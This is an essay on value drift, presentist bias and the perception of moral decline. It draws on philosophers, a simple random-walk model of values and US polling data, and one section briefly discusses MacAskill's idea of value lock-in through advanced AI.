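# Value drift and value decline: judging the values of future generations

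## What it means to say that a later generation's values are worse

A society's values change from one generation to the next, and people seldom agree on whether a given change is a gain or a loss. A churchgoing mother in Western Europe or North America in 1900 might have seen decay in much of what people there commonly thought in 2000: that an unhappy couple may divorce, that a wife owes her husband no obedience, and that staying home on Sunday is nobody else's business. Many people today call the same changes progress. In *Moral Progress*, Musschenga and Meynen (2017) expect that most Dutch people now would agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but they doubt that the Dutch of the sixteenth century would say so.

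The mother and her descendants may agree on all the facts about what changed and still judge the change differently, because they use different standards. The same problem faces anyone who expects the people of 2060 or 2100 to hold worse values and wants to act on that expectation. Whether that person is right depends first on what it means to call those values worse.

### Values, drift and decline

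Values are the things people think matter and use to judge actions, institutions and lives. People's behaviour can conflict with their values for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* gives the example of farm animals: people in Western societies now tend to think that animals' interests deserve weight, and many find factory farming hard to justify, but most still eat what factory farms produce. People can also change their minds without changing their values. Someone who gives up angling because she comes to believe that fish feel pain may have thought all along that needless pain is bad, in which case only her belief about fish has changed.

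The definition of values used here is deliberately broad. It includes devotion to God and loyalty to kin, which can matter enormously to someone without protecting anybody else. Musschenga and Meynen note that most writers on moral progress use "moral" more narrowly, for rules that protect others from a person's actions, while some include everything that guides a person towards a good life.

Value drift is change in a society's prevailing values over time, whether for better or worse, but not everyone uses the term so neutrally. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could go badly wrong, describes one society's goals as having "drifted for the worse", and its next example of drifting values is the Red Scare, the American campaign against suspected communists between 1947 and 1957. A reader could easily conclude from this passage that drift is inherently harmful.

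Value decline is change in prevailing values that makes them worse by some stated standard, and moral progress is change that makes them better by such a standard. The same change can therefore be decline by one standard and progress by another, and these judgments contradict each other only if someone claims that one of the standards is the right one. Musschenga and Meynen hold that a change counts as progress only if the later state is better overall than the earlier one. They give the example of a patient who gains weight, which alone does not show that his health is returning.

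A later generation's values can be worse in a particular respect even when there is no answer to whether they are worse overall. Many people think, for example, that modern societies have gained individual freedom and lost community. If no amount of freedom makes up for the loss of community, the overall question may have no answer. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Musschenga and Meynen quote, accepts that gains can sometimes be weighed against losses, and that sometimes there is no common scale and no overall judgment is possible.

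### Three meanings of "worse"

Someone who says that her grandchildren's values will be worse may mean only that they will differ from hers. But her values would differ from theirs by just as much, and a difference need not be bad even in her own view. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that he is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and so can easily imagine a future civilisation that firmly counts them as people and condemns his own for how it treated them. That civilisation's values would differ from his but might be wiser.

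Someone who calls a later generation's values worse may mean that her own values rank theirs lower. This ranking depends on who does it, so two generations can each truthfully say that the other's values are worse, just as two people on opposite banks of a river can each truthfully call the other's side the far side. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) presents a sceptic's argument that if you accept the mainstream morality of your time, you will find it closer to correct than what came before. This is "pretty close to just being an analytic truth", that is, true by the meaning of the words. Someone raised with Spartan warrior values, or those of a Virginia plantation, would think that today's morality had gone astray.

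She may instead mean that her grandchildren's values are worse by a non-circular standard, one that does not assume either generation's values are correct. If she says that the values of 2060 are worse than those of 2020 by such a standard, and her grandson says they are better by the same standard, at least one of them is mistaken. Philosophers have proposed standards based on how a change in values came about, on the consequences of holding the new values, and on what people would accept if they knew more and had time to think.

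Such a standard is hard to find, and people can easily believe they have one when they don't. Most judgments of moral progress rest on what Musschenga and Meynen call an evaluative base, a set of moral beliefs that the judge already holds. They think that for many purposes it is enough if the judge's audience shares this base, so the Dutch can assess the last century of Dutch history by Dutch values. This is sensible when the judge is addressing compatriots, but it doesn't help in judging people who will live in 2100, because they are not part of the audience.

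The philosopher Dale Jamieson's index of moral progress shows how hard it is to find a standard that doesn't depend on one's own outlook. The index includes the abolition of war and slavery, less poverty and class privilege, more liberty, more power for marginalised groups, and respect for animals and nature. Jamieson argues that utilitarians, Kantians and others can all endorse it, which suggests that it doesn't depend on any one outlook. But he also concedes that it may reflect the liberal culture of his own time, and it ranks any hierarchical or warrior society as backward. A defender can fairly reply that a standard does not fail merely because it agrees with the person who uses it. But the defender still has to give a reason to trust the index that a member of the warrior society could weigh without first becoming a liberal.

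Because one word covers all three meanings, an argument can shift from one to another unnoticed. The mother in 1900 predicts that by 2000 people will think a marriage may end because one spouse is unhappy. She is right, and their view differs from hers. She adds that they will take their vows lightly, which is bad, and by her values it is. She then concludes that the coming century will be one of moral decline, which any government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren ought to prevent, whatever its creed. Only this conclusion makes a claim on people who do not share her view of vows, and nothing she said before supports it.

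The gap in the mother's reasoning is easier to see if we swap the dates. A divorced woman in 2000 looks back at 1900, when respectable people thought that a wife should stay with a husband she feared. That view differs from hers, and by her values it is cruel, so she concludes that the values of 1900 were worse by any standard. Her reasoning has the same form as the mother's but reaches the opposite conclusion, so the form alone cannot establish either. The mother also needs the premise that keeping a vow matters more than escaping misery, whatever anybody thinks about it, and the divorced woman needs the reverse. One of those premises may well be correct. Most readers now will feel sure which one, but that does not establish it, because the mother felt sure too.

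Presentist bias is the habit of judging other generations' values by today's without noticing that the choice of standard determines the result. Someone who says future values will be worse, but recognizes that this judgment rests on their own standards, is not showing this bias. The term "presentism" also has two largely unrelated meanings. Historians use it for reading the past through present-day ideas, for instance by treating a medieval guild as an early trade union. In the philosophy of time, it is the view that only present things exist, so neither Socrates nor a child born in 2150 exists.

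Hopeful people can also fail to notice the standard they are judging by. Vox, the American news site, asked 15 experts on moral philosophy and public policy which of today's practices people will find unthinkable in fifty years. According to *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, all but one assumed that history would move towards the views they advocated. This is a blogger's reading of some short essays, and the question practically invited each writer to name something they already deplored. Still, an expert who expects the future to agree with him will foresee progress because he is judging the future by his own values, as the mother in 1900 was when she foresaw decay.

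### Lock-in, and why the date of advanced AI matters

Through most of history, a generation that disliked its successors' values could do little about it. Lock-in, the fixing of one set of values for a very long time, would change that, and writers on the subject mostly discuss advanced AI as the means. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Values lock in worldwide at a given moment if many different values might have won out among powerful actors before it, but afterwards all such actors hold values from a much smaller set and will very probably never leave it. Their values can still change within that set. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might bring this about by writing a constitution and building an artificial general intelligence whose goal is to enforce it.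 The power would store copies of the AI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not strayed. The economist Robin Hanson is unconvinced, and points out in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that firms, cities and nations also outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly.

If MacAskill is even partly right, it matters when the first very powerful systems arrive, because they may fix the values of their time. Deliberately postponing the most advanced AI, by anything from a few years to several decades, would mean that a different generation's values might be fixed instead. Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that AI built in a more prejudiced period would have carried that period's prejudices, and that AI built soon could perpetuate the defects of today's values. *Don't leave your fingerprints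 on the future*, an essay on what AI developers should aim for, asks the reader to imagine the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago. This alarms modern readers because they rank Roman morals below their own, but a Roman would have seen nothing to regret. People who favour delay because they expect the next generation to be wiser, or oppose it because they expect it to be more corrupt, need "worse" in its most demanding sense, but often have only a ranking by their own values. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), see lower stakes in the timing because they think writers on lock-in underestimate how liberal societies, with markets under democratic government, have avoided similar predicted crises.

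### Three test cases

Three invented changes of values serve as test cases for the proposed standards. They are not forecasts. Each takes place over thirty years and starts from the same imaginary country, a rich democracy where most people prize personal liberty, treat religion as a private matter and give farm animals a little moral weight.

In case A, concern for animals spreads through open argument. Campaigners publish, farmers answer them, and both sides appear on television and stand for election. Nobody loses a job or a platform over it. The facts about animal pain are well known from the beginning, so the change is in how much weight people give them. After thirty years most people believe that an animal's suffering counts for a great deal, and they accept more expensive food and the end of some old farming customs. Some farming families think that the country has lost its sense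 of proportion.

In case B, individual liberty declines because a state censors and punishes dissent. In the early years people care about liberty as much as ever but keep quiet, so only their behaviour has changed. By the thirtieth year a whole generation has passed through censored schools, many older people have stopped arguing for liberty even in private, and most people sincerely think that order and loyalty matter more than the freedom to speak. A commenter in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, a 2019 discussion about changes in individual people's values, distinguished changes caused by a blow to the head, by years of propaganda, and by a half-conscious sense that some opinion brings status. The change in case B comes from propaganda, with a good deal of status-seeking among the ambitious.

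In case C, duty to family and faith overtakes personal choice because religious families have more children. This can happen without any adult changing his mind or anyone being forced or persuaded. Suppose that 40 per cent of young adults at the start put duty first, that they have on average twice as many children as the rest, and that all the children keep their parents' outlook. The ratio in the next generation is then 0.4 × 2 to 0.6, so 57 per cent of it puts duty first. If one in ten of the children from religious homes abandons that outlook and nobody else adopts it, the figure is still 51 per cent. Duty is now the majority view among people coming of age, and it becomes the majority view in the whole country as older people die.

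In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that a society's higher fertility does not show that it is morally superior. It does not show that the society is morally inferior either. Many secular readers will feel that case C is a loss, but will find it harder than in case B to say what went wrong. A devout reader may not have this trouble, because case C is progress by her standard. Musschenga and Meynen report that Jamieson expects resistance to his index from people who think moral progress consists in the spread of Christianity or Buddhism, or in greater fidelity to the Koran or the Torah.

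A liberal reader will tend to approve of both the outcome and the method in case A and to dislike both in case B, which makes it hard to tell which of the two drives the verdict. One can find out by exchanging the methods, so that the censors of case B spend their thirty years teaching kindness to animals and the people of case A argue themselves, freely and at length, out of their attachment to free speech.

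## Why each generation tends to rank its own values highest

People who judge the past by present values can see progress even where values have only changed without direction. A small model based on Schwitzgebel's *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* shows how. Schwitzgebel asks the reader to imagine that a culture's values consist of 26 numbers, labelled A to Z, each between −1 and +1. One society might put racial egalitarianism at +0.8 and regard it as a great good, while another puts it at −0.3 and thinks people ought to favour their own race. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, the numbers change without direction and each society endorses whatever values it happens to have reached. On the Arc of History Theory, they tend slowly, with setbacks, towards the objectively best values.

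### Scoring other generations

The post doesn't specify how one society judges another or how fast the numbers change, so the model needs a rule for each. A generation scores any set of values by adding up the squared differences from its own values on each of the 26 numbers and making the total negative. Its own values then score 0 and all others score less. If two societies differed only on racial egalitarianism, with one at +0.8 and the other at −0.3, each would score the other's values at −1.21.

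Suppose each number changes by a random amount every generation, independently of the others and with equal chances of rising or falling. If the standard deviation of these changes is 0.05, about two in three are smaller than 0.05, and only one in twenty is larger than 0.1.

Because the steps are independent, their expected squares add up. The expected squared difference on a single number is 0.05², or 0.0025, after one generation and 0.01 after four. Over all 26 numbers, the difference after four generations totals 0.26, so a generation gives the values of people four generations away an expected score of −0.26. This is a modest change, equivalent to every number moving by 0.1 on a scale two units long.

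The distance between two generations is the same in either direction, so the score is −0.26 whether the other generation is earlier or later. Assuming 25 years per generation, or four generations per century, the expected scores are as follows.

| | Values of 1900 | Values of 2000 | Values of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by people in 1900 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.52 |
| Scored by people in 2000 | −0.26 | 0 | −0.26 |
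| Scored by people in 2100 | −0.52 | −0.26 | 0 |

People in 2000 see a century of improvement behind them and expect a century of decline ahead. The churchgoing mother of 1900 expects decline from her own day onwards, and people in 2100 see two centuries of improvement leading up to them. All of them read the scores correctly, even though no values in the model are better or worse than any others.

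Each generation ranks itself highest because of the scoring rule alone, which is the sceptic's "analytic truth" again. Because values change in random steps, more distant generations also tend to score lower. With 26 numbers this pattern is fairly regular, since so many steps rarely cancel out. Someone who compares the generation four back with the one five back will find the older one closer to her own values only about one time in nine, compared with about four times in ten if values consisted of a single number. A reader who goes back through history century by century will therefore see fairly steady improvement towards her own time, and may take the steadiness as evidence that something is driving it.

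She might then extrapolate the rising scores and expect the people of 2100 to score even higher, although by her own measure they cannot score above 0 and will probably score about −0.26. Or she might correctly predict the fall but announce that values are about to decline, when the lower scores would only show that people's values are further from her own.

### A steady trend, and a test for one

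Suppose now that each number also moves by 0.025 in a fixed direction every generation, half the size of a typical random step. The trend alone shifts a number by 0.1 in four generations and by 0.2 in eight, so when the time doubles, the squared distance due to the trend quadruples. The squared distance due to random steps only doubles. The expected score of a generation *k* generations away is

−26 × (0.0025*k* + 0.000625*k*²).

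At four generations, the random steps and the trend each subtract 0.26, giving −0.52. At eight generations, the random steps subtract 0.52 and the trend subtracts 1.04, giving −1.56.

A historian with good measurements of past values could use this difference to detect a trend, because a squared distance that grows faster than in proportion to time suggests that something is pushing values in one direction. But the scores would be the same if every trend were reversed, so a society moving toward the best possible values and one moving toward the worst would both see improvement behind them and decline ahead. If the Arc of History Theory is true, people should expect to dislike their descendants' values more than if it is false. In this example, the people of 2000 give their wiser descendants of 2100 a score of −0.52, whereas they would give descendants whose values had merely drifted −0.26.

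Schwitzgebel proposes a test that does not rely on any generation's scores. If the correct number for some value is +0.8, cultures that start near it should stay there or soon return if they stray, and cultures that start at −0.6 should move towards it over time, perhaps with some reversals. He calls values that attract cultures in this way magnetic. According to the Random Walk Theory, no values are magnetic, and any trend is temporary and equally likely to go in either direction across cultures. Testing this would require surveying moral values in many cultures over several centuries or, better, millennia. Researchers could ask whether societies that come to value democratic representation tend to keep valuing it, whether norms of sexual purity have loosened across cultures or only ebbed and flowed, and whether societies that reject the worst kinds of racism seldom slide back. Schwitzgebel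 concedes that such a survey would be difficult to do well.

In the model, it is hard to tell a trend from random steps. Over two centuries, a trend of 0.025 per generation moves a number by 0.2, while random steps alone typically move it by about 0.14. Even with no trend, about four of the 26 numbers will have moved by 0.2 or more. One culture's record over two centuries is therefore weak evidence for or against a trend, and records from more cultures help only to the extent that those cultures have not copied one another. Over two thousand years, the same trend would move a number across the entire scale, while random steps would typically move it by less than half a unit, but there is little good evidence of what most people valued two thousand years ago.

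If the survey found magnetic values, that would refute the Random Walk Theory, but it would not show that those values are the right ones. Societies might converge on a value because it helps them win wars, because it suits people who live in cities, or because one powerful country exports it. If governments everywhere learned to censor as in case B, order and loyalty would become magnetic. A survey that found no magnetic values would not show that there are no moral truths either, since people might be bad at finding them.

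### Ideals that run ahead of attitudes

So far each generation has scored others by its own prevailing attitudes. But people can think their attitudes fall short of what they should be. In the country of case A, people at the start might give an animal's suffering a weight of +0.1 in their everyday judgments but agree, on reflection, that it deserves +0.4. If they score by this ideal, their own generation gets −0.09 instead of 0, because the score is minus the square of the 0.3 gap.

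If the next generation moves 0.2 towards the ideal and nothing else changes, it scores −0.01, so the children's values are better than their parents' by the parents' own standard. The parents could expect this without assuming that the future is wise. They only needed to know where their own attitudes fell short and have some reason to think the gap would narrow.

But their other values keep drifting. Random steps lower the score by about 0.065 per generation, so if the shift takes one generation, the children score about −0.075, still slightly ahead of their parents. If it takes two generations, the score is about −0.14 and the gain is lost. Over four generations, the random steps lower the score by 0.26, and the great-great-grandchildren score −0.27 even though they treat animals almost exactly as their ancestors hoped.

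Parents with more unmet ideals can be more hopeful. If they fall short by 0.3 on each of four numbers, they score their own generation at −0.36. Great-great-grandchildren who have moved 0.2 towards all four ideals will score about −0.30 after drift. A reforming generation can therefore expect a century of progress without contradicting itself, provided its attitudes fall short of its ideals in several respects and its successors move towards most of those ideals.

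A minority that dislikes the prevailing values of its own time is in a similar position. In case C, the devout share of young adults grows from 40 to 57 per cent. If the devout put duty to family and faith at +0.8 and everyone else puts it at 0, the average among young adults rises from 0.32 to 0.46. The score of that average rises from −0.23 to −0.12 by the devout standard, but falls from −0.10 to −0.21 by the standard of the others. Treating the generation as a single judge would hide these opposite trends.

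A sceptic about moral progress may ask for a possible history in which people today come to think the values of several centuries ago were better than their own, and go on thinking so for a hundred years without changing their values. Such a history is hard to describe because a society that came to think older values were better would adopt them. If no possible history would lead a society to report a decline, the sceptic argues, then a report of progress is no evidence that progress has occurred.

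Much the same is true of knowledge. If physicists thought the physics of 1300 was better than theirs, they would switch to it, so no generation of physicists will say for long that its physics is worse than its ancestors'. We can still tell that physics has improved since 1300, because aeroplanes fly whatever their passengers believe. The sceptic's challenge shows that the latest generation's approval is not, by itself, evidence of improvement. People who believe in moral progress need evidence that doesn't depend on what people believe, and this is much harder to find.

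Some cultures have seen their ancestors as better than themselves. The Greek poet Hesiod placed himself in an age of iron that followed a golden age and others, and Hindu tradition describes four ages, of which the present one is the worst. People in such cultures could hold this view for centuries without becoming like their ancestors, because they thought that they lacked their ancestors' strength or that the world no longer allowed such lives. Yet much of what they lamented was conduct. If a society shares its ancestors' ideals but fails to live up to them, its values may not have declined. It is harder to find people who rank older values above the ones they endorse without reservation, since endorsing the older values in that way would mean holding them.

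Schwitzgebel mentions a related complication, the perennial complaint that "kids these days" fall short of some imagined past, a tendency that survey researchers have tried to measure. The model can explain some of this. A woman of 75 who has kept the values of her youth, which are now about two generations old, will score today's young people at about −0.13. She will see decline over the past fifty years, while her grandchildren will see improvement over the same period.

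### The induction from past error

Someone who notices that almost every generation has approved of its own values might become suspicious of his own generation's approval. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues from this suspicion that modern Western societies are probably doing something terrible without realising it. He means serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of the society share responsibility.

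1. People can do grave wrong while sincerely thinking that they do right.
2. Nearly every society before ours did so.
3. We are no better placed than they were to notice our own errors.
4. So we are probably doing grave wrong too.

A society can be sincere and still do wrong only if some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Williams states this assumption and writes for moral realists, who accept it. A relativist would say that a sincere society has nothing to be mistaken about. Williams also rejects the view that ignorance always excuses wrongdoing. He supposes that some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition, and thinks their sincerity might lessen the punishment they deserved but would not stop their lives from being moral failures.

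To support the claim about earlier societies, he points to crusaders, inquisitors, conquistadors, colonisers and slave-owners. He suspects that every society other than ours practised oppressive discrimination, waged unnecessary wars or exploited foreigners, and sanctioned torture. He says that he is no historian and that it is only his impression that many wrongdoers were sincere, but the argument requires only enough sincere people to show that decent intentions offer little protection.

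Williams compares our position to that of the Romans, who kept slaves and crucified people but congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. He thinks this was real progress, but that the Romans couldn't see how much further they had to go. His own parents grew up when racial segregation was taken for granted in America. If present values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he calls it naive, even "un-Copernican", to assume that we live at such a privileged moment. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects its parents to have got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

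We have a longer record of other people's mistakes than the Romans had, we can read the arguments of people whom earlier societies silenced, and we know more about the minds of animals and infants. These advantages should make some errors less likely. But the Romans also knew more than their predecessors, and knowing more in general does not show that we have no grave moral errors left.

Williams's second argument does not depend on history. Suppose someone makes fifteen independent judgments that something is not a moral catastrophe, for example legal abortion, the American rate of imprisonment, or our response to world poverty, and is 95 per cent confident in each. The probability that all fifteen are right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is wrong. Williams considers this figure generous to us, because a full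 list would be much longer and because on many questions a society can err in opposite directions, for instance by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. The figure depends on the invented 95 per cent and on the judgments being independent. If a single mistake lay behind several of them, the chance that all fifteen were right would be higher.

Neither argument implies that our grandchildren will do better. One of Williams's candidates for a present catastrophe is the slaughter of animals. If pigs have even a hundredth of human consciousness, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing a hundred million of them a year in the United States is a catastrophe. The people of case A would agree, and would think that their thirty years of argument had begun to correct it. The mother of 1900 would have welcomed another of his candidates. Williams says that more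 than eight hundred thousand American couples a year divorce after promising to stay together until death, and that this could be a catastrophe if keeping faith matters as much as avoiding harm. Later generations may be about to correct us if we are wrong about animals, but if we are wrong about vows, earlier generations were closer to the truth and later ones may move further from it.

Williams therefore recommends improving a society's ability to find and correct its errors. He wants faster intellectual progress, especially in ethics, because changes made without recognizing what is wrong would be random and as likely to make things worse as better. He also wants society to remain flexible, and he warns against measures like the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing civil war. Had the states ratified it, it would have denied the federal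 government the power to abolish slavery and barred any later amendment on the matter. He thinks even defenders of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. He prefers laws with sunset clauses, which expire unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them. The same reasoning counts against locking in any generation's values, including those of a generation that thinks itself unusually enlightened.

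### Whether the argument is circular

The induction starts from the premise that nearly every earlier society had grave blind spots, and Williams uses present values to identify them. In the model, every generation would judge all its predecessors' values to be worse than its own, however the numbers had changed. A Spartan philosopher could have judged his ancestors mistaken by his own values because they let weaklings live and preferred trade to war. The premise might therefore show only that earlier societies were different from ours.

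A moral realist can make the argument without assuming which side is right. If one society thinks slavery is permissible and another thinks it is an abomination, at least one of them is gravely mistaken. There have been a great many such disagreements, so most societies must have been wrong about something important, and ours has no obvious claim to be the exception. However, this version of the argument doesn't identify any particular error. Counting how many generations held each view is also a poor way to decide which is right, because most generations that took a position on slavery accepted it.

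Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answers the objection without assuming realism. In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), he looks for a way to make decisions that will still look good in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress. His leading candidate combines utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest good for the greatest number, with sentientism, the view that any being that can feel pleasure or suffering matters. Some readers objected that future people will merely have different views, and that it is circular to judge the growing acceptance of homosexuality by today's standards and call it progress.

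In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes that the reader considers to be progress, rather than whatever changes happen to come next. The reader might consider them progress because they approach an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. Karnofsky doubts that morality is objective, but he cares what a future version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his present choices. He compares this with taste in art, which he considers subjective even though people can meaningfully try to improve theirs. He has nothing more to say to a reader who sees the acceptance of homosexuality as just another random change, and thinks they simply disagree.

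In the model's terms, Karnofsky scores by an ideal that may differ from present attitudes, and he admits that the ideal is his own. This makes his position coherent and free of presentist bias, but limits what he can claim. The mother of 1900 can define progress in the same way, as the changes she would endorse after more learning and prayer, and she may then find that the twentieth century contained very little of it. Trusting a future self who has reflected well also would not commit Karnofsky to trusting a future society, because propaganda, fashion and birth rates can change what millions of people think without anyone having reflected, as cases B and C illustrate.

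It is also puzzling how anyone could get ahead of moral progress. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by the pseudonymous American writer Gwern, compares moral progress with the stock market, where prices should already reflect any rise that everybody can foresee. If people knew that they would be right to give animals more weight in fifty years, they would have reason to do so now. Gwern allows that ethics may be less efficient than markets, so that an unusually clever person, or a young one without settled habits, could be ahead of everyone else. Another explanation is the gap between people's ideals and their attitudes. Gwern writes that Thomas Jefferson surely saw that slavery was on its way out, but he kept his slaves.

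### Groups that lost moral standing

Much of the case for moral progress, and for expecting it to continue, rests on what the philosopher Peter Singer called the expanding circle, the idea that people have gradually extended moral concern from family to nation to all humanity and then to animals. Gwern argues that the pattern looks so clear partly because people leave out the groups that have lost standing. If a society's values are represented by 26 numbers that change at random, some will have moved a long way over any two centuries. People who hold the resulting values will approve of those changes whichever direction they went, so a list of them will look like steady progress towards the present.

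Gwern's own examples include the gods, who once stood near the centre of moral life. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and reported Pan's complaint that the city neglected his sacrifices. The authorities listened respectfully and made amends. Snakes and other animals have lost their sacred status. Medieval courts sometimes tried rats and insects and acquitted them, whereas billions of animals now live in factory farms. Opponents of abortion would add unborn children, though Gwern suggests that attitudes to abortion and infanticide have moved back and forth over the centuries. Torture has also risen and fallen. Some northern European peoples used little of it before Roman rule, much more under it, less after Rome fell, and more again when early modern states revived Roman law, before they finally gave it up. On prisoners, Gwern quotes the American journalist Adam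 Gopnik, who estimated that at least fifty thousand men in the United States wake up in solitary confinement every day.

Some of these are changes in factual belief rather than in values. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, pointed out that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have not advanced morally, just as a man does not become humane by putting away his mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice. Likewise, an atheist who ignores Pan has not demoted him, since the atheist does not think Pan exists. This removes many of the gods from the list, but also some items from the usual list of moral gains. Gwern suggests that the United States has not executed a traitor in decades partly because no traitor could now bring about an invasion, and expects that a real threat would bring executions back.

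A change of belief cannot explain everything, since most people in most countries still profess a religion. Gwern notes that Icelanders have delayed construction for the sake of elves, but that the building goes ahead in the end. A change of belief also cannot explain attitudes toward prisoners, since no one doubts that prisoners exist. It is also unclear whether concern for future people has grown or shrunk. Gwern points to low birth rates and high public debt as signs of neglect, but calls any answer shaky.

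Gwern's essay shows how much a tally of moral gains and losses depends on who compiles it. Its examples are as selective as the lists Gwern criticizes, and they don't measure whether the moral circle has grown or shrunk on balance. One example is New College, Oxford, which William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed. The college now has one chaplain and no clerks, and prays for him twice a year. Gwern takes the story from Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college and a famous atheist, who admits to "a twinge of guilt".

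## Surveys and experiments on the perception of moral decline

In the random-walk model, people at any date look back and see values improving towards their own. Yet when pollsters ask whether morality has got better or worse, most people say worse. These answers are compatible with the model because the polls mostly ask about conduct, such as whether people are as honest and helpful as they used to be. The polls still matter for forecasts of later generations' values, because someone who expects her grandchildren's values to be worse often bases this on a sense that morality is already declining.

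### Reports of decline since 1949

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, searched the archives of large polling organisations for questions about whether other people's morality had changed. They found 177 such questions, asked of representative samples totalling 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of these questions, a majority reported decline. The share of Americans reporting decline did not detectably change over those seventy years. In 59 other countries, 354,120 people answered 58 similar questions between 1996 and 2007, and a majority reported decline on 86 per cent of them.

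Most of these questions were only about whether morality had declined, so in 2020 the two psychologists measured how much people thought it had declined. They asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one study, the average rating from 698 participants was 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for people in 2010 and 4.39 for people in 2020. Both liberals and conservatives reported a decline, but conservatives reported a larger one. In a study where participants looked back to the year of their birth, older participants reported the same decline per year as younger ones, and more decline in total only because they were looking back over more years.

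Respondents did see some improvement. In the archived polls, 59 per cent said that Americans treated black people better than before, 51 per cent said the same about people with physical disabilities, and 50 per cent about gay people. American values on these matters have changed a great deal, and people who hold the new values see the change as progress, as the model predicts. Honesty and kindness are different because Americans valued them in 1949 and still do. Someone who reports a decline in honesty usually means that people now fall further short of a standard that both generations share.

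### Whether conduct has got worse

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested whether people really had become less kind and honest by looking for questions about current behaviour that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years. They found 107, which nearly 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. The questions ranged from the general, such as whether most people try to be helpful, to the specific, such as whether the respondent had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variance in the answers. The figure was below 0.2 per cent in 33 foreign samples with 7.4 million people. Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite an analysis of laboratory games in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017, but most people they asked thought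 it had fallen.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's essay *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, disputes the claim that nothing much has changed. On one of the repeated questions, the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted has fallen from about 45 to about 30 per cent in some fifty years, a drop Alexander calls "precipitous and concerning". By Mastroianni and Gilbert's method, this change is negligible because the year explains only 0.8 per cent of the variance. Alexander suspects that this statistic makes a large change look small, though he says he is not a statistician.

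Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the share saying yes falls steadily from 0.45 to 0.30 and pollsters interview equally many people each year. The variance of the yearly averages is then 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019. The variance of the individual answers, which average 0.375, is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The year therefore explains only about 0.8 per cent of the variance, even though the share of trusting people has fallen by a third, because people within any one year differ far more than the yearly averages do. If the share fell from 55 to 45 per cent, the year would explain about 0.3 per cent. An average below that figure rules out a general collapse in decency, but not a decline of several points.

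The repeated questions also cover a much shorter period than the reports of decline. By Alexander's count, one American series reaches back to the 1960s, three more begin in the 1970s, and most run from about 2000 to 2015. In the oldest, people were asked whether they are afraid to walk alone at night near their homes. The share who are afraid has only risen from 34 to 37 per cent, although the rate of violent crime is about two and a half times as high as it was in the 1960s. One reason may be that many people moved to safer suburbs. Alexander argues that polls of this kind can miss a large change in either direction. He doesn't conclude that Americans have become worse, and he notes that violent crime is lower than in 1990 and homicide lower than in 1900. The polls are reasonable evidence against a steep fall in everyday kindness since 2000, but weak evidence about the half century before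 that.

### Biased memory or changed standards

Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that two biases combine to make people see decline. People notice bad behaviour more than good, and the news media report a lot of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones or lose more of their emotional force, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally, because they hear mostly good things about them, and less in the years before they were born, because they have no memories of that time.

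The researchers tested the first prediction by asking 283 Americans to compare 2005 with 2020. Participants rated people in general 0.36 points less moral in 2020, but rated the individuals they had known throughout that period 0.23 points more moral. The researchers had excluded 217 of the original 500 participants, most of them for failing attention checks, and the decline for people in general is not statistically significant when those participants are included.

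The second prediction has firmer support. In 2021, 387 participants rated how moral people are today and how moral people were when the participants were 20, when they were born, and 20 and 40 years before their birth. *Report #10* (2024) from Transparent Replications, a project that repeats recently published psychology experiments, describes the same study with 533 new participants. The table shows how much the average rating changed from each date to the next.

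| Period | Mastroianni and Gilbert | Transparent Replications |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 20 years before birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| From 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| From birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| From age 20 to today | −0.68 | −0.73 |

In both studies, people thought the decline began around the time they were born. The replication makes it very likely that Americans do see things this way, but it doesn't test whether they are wrong or whether biases in exposure and memory are the cause. Mastroianni and Gilbert say only that these biases are a viable candidate.

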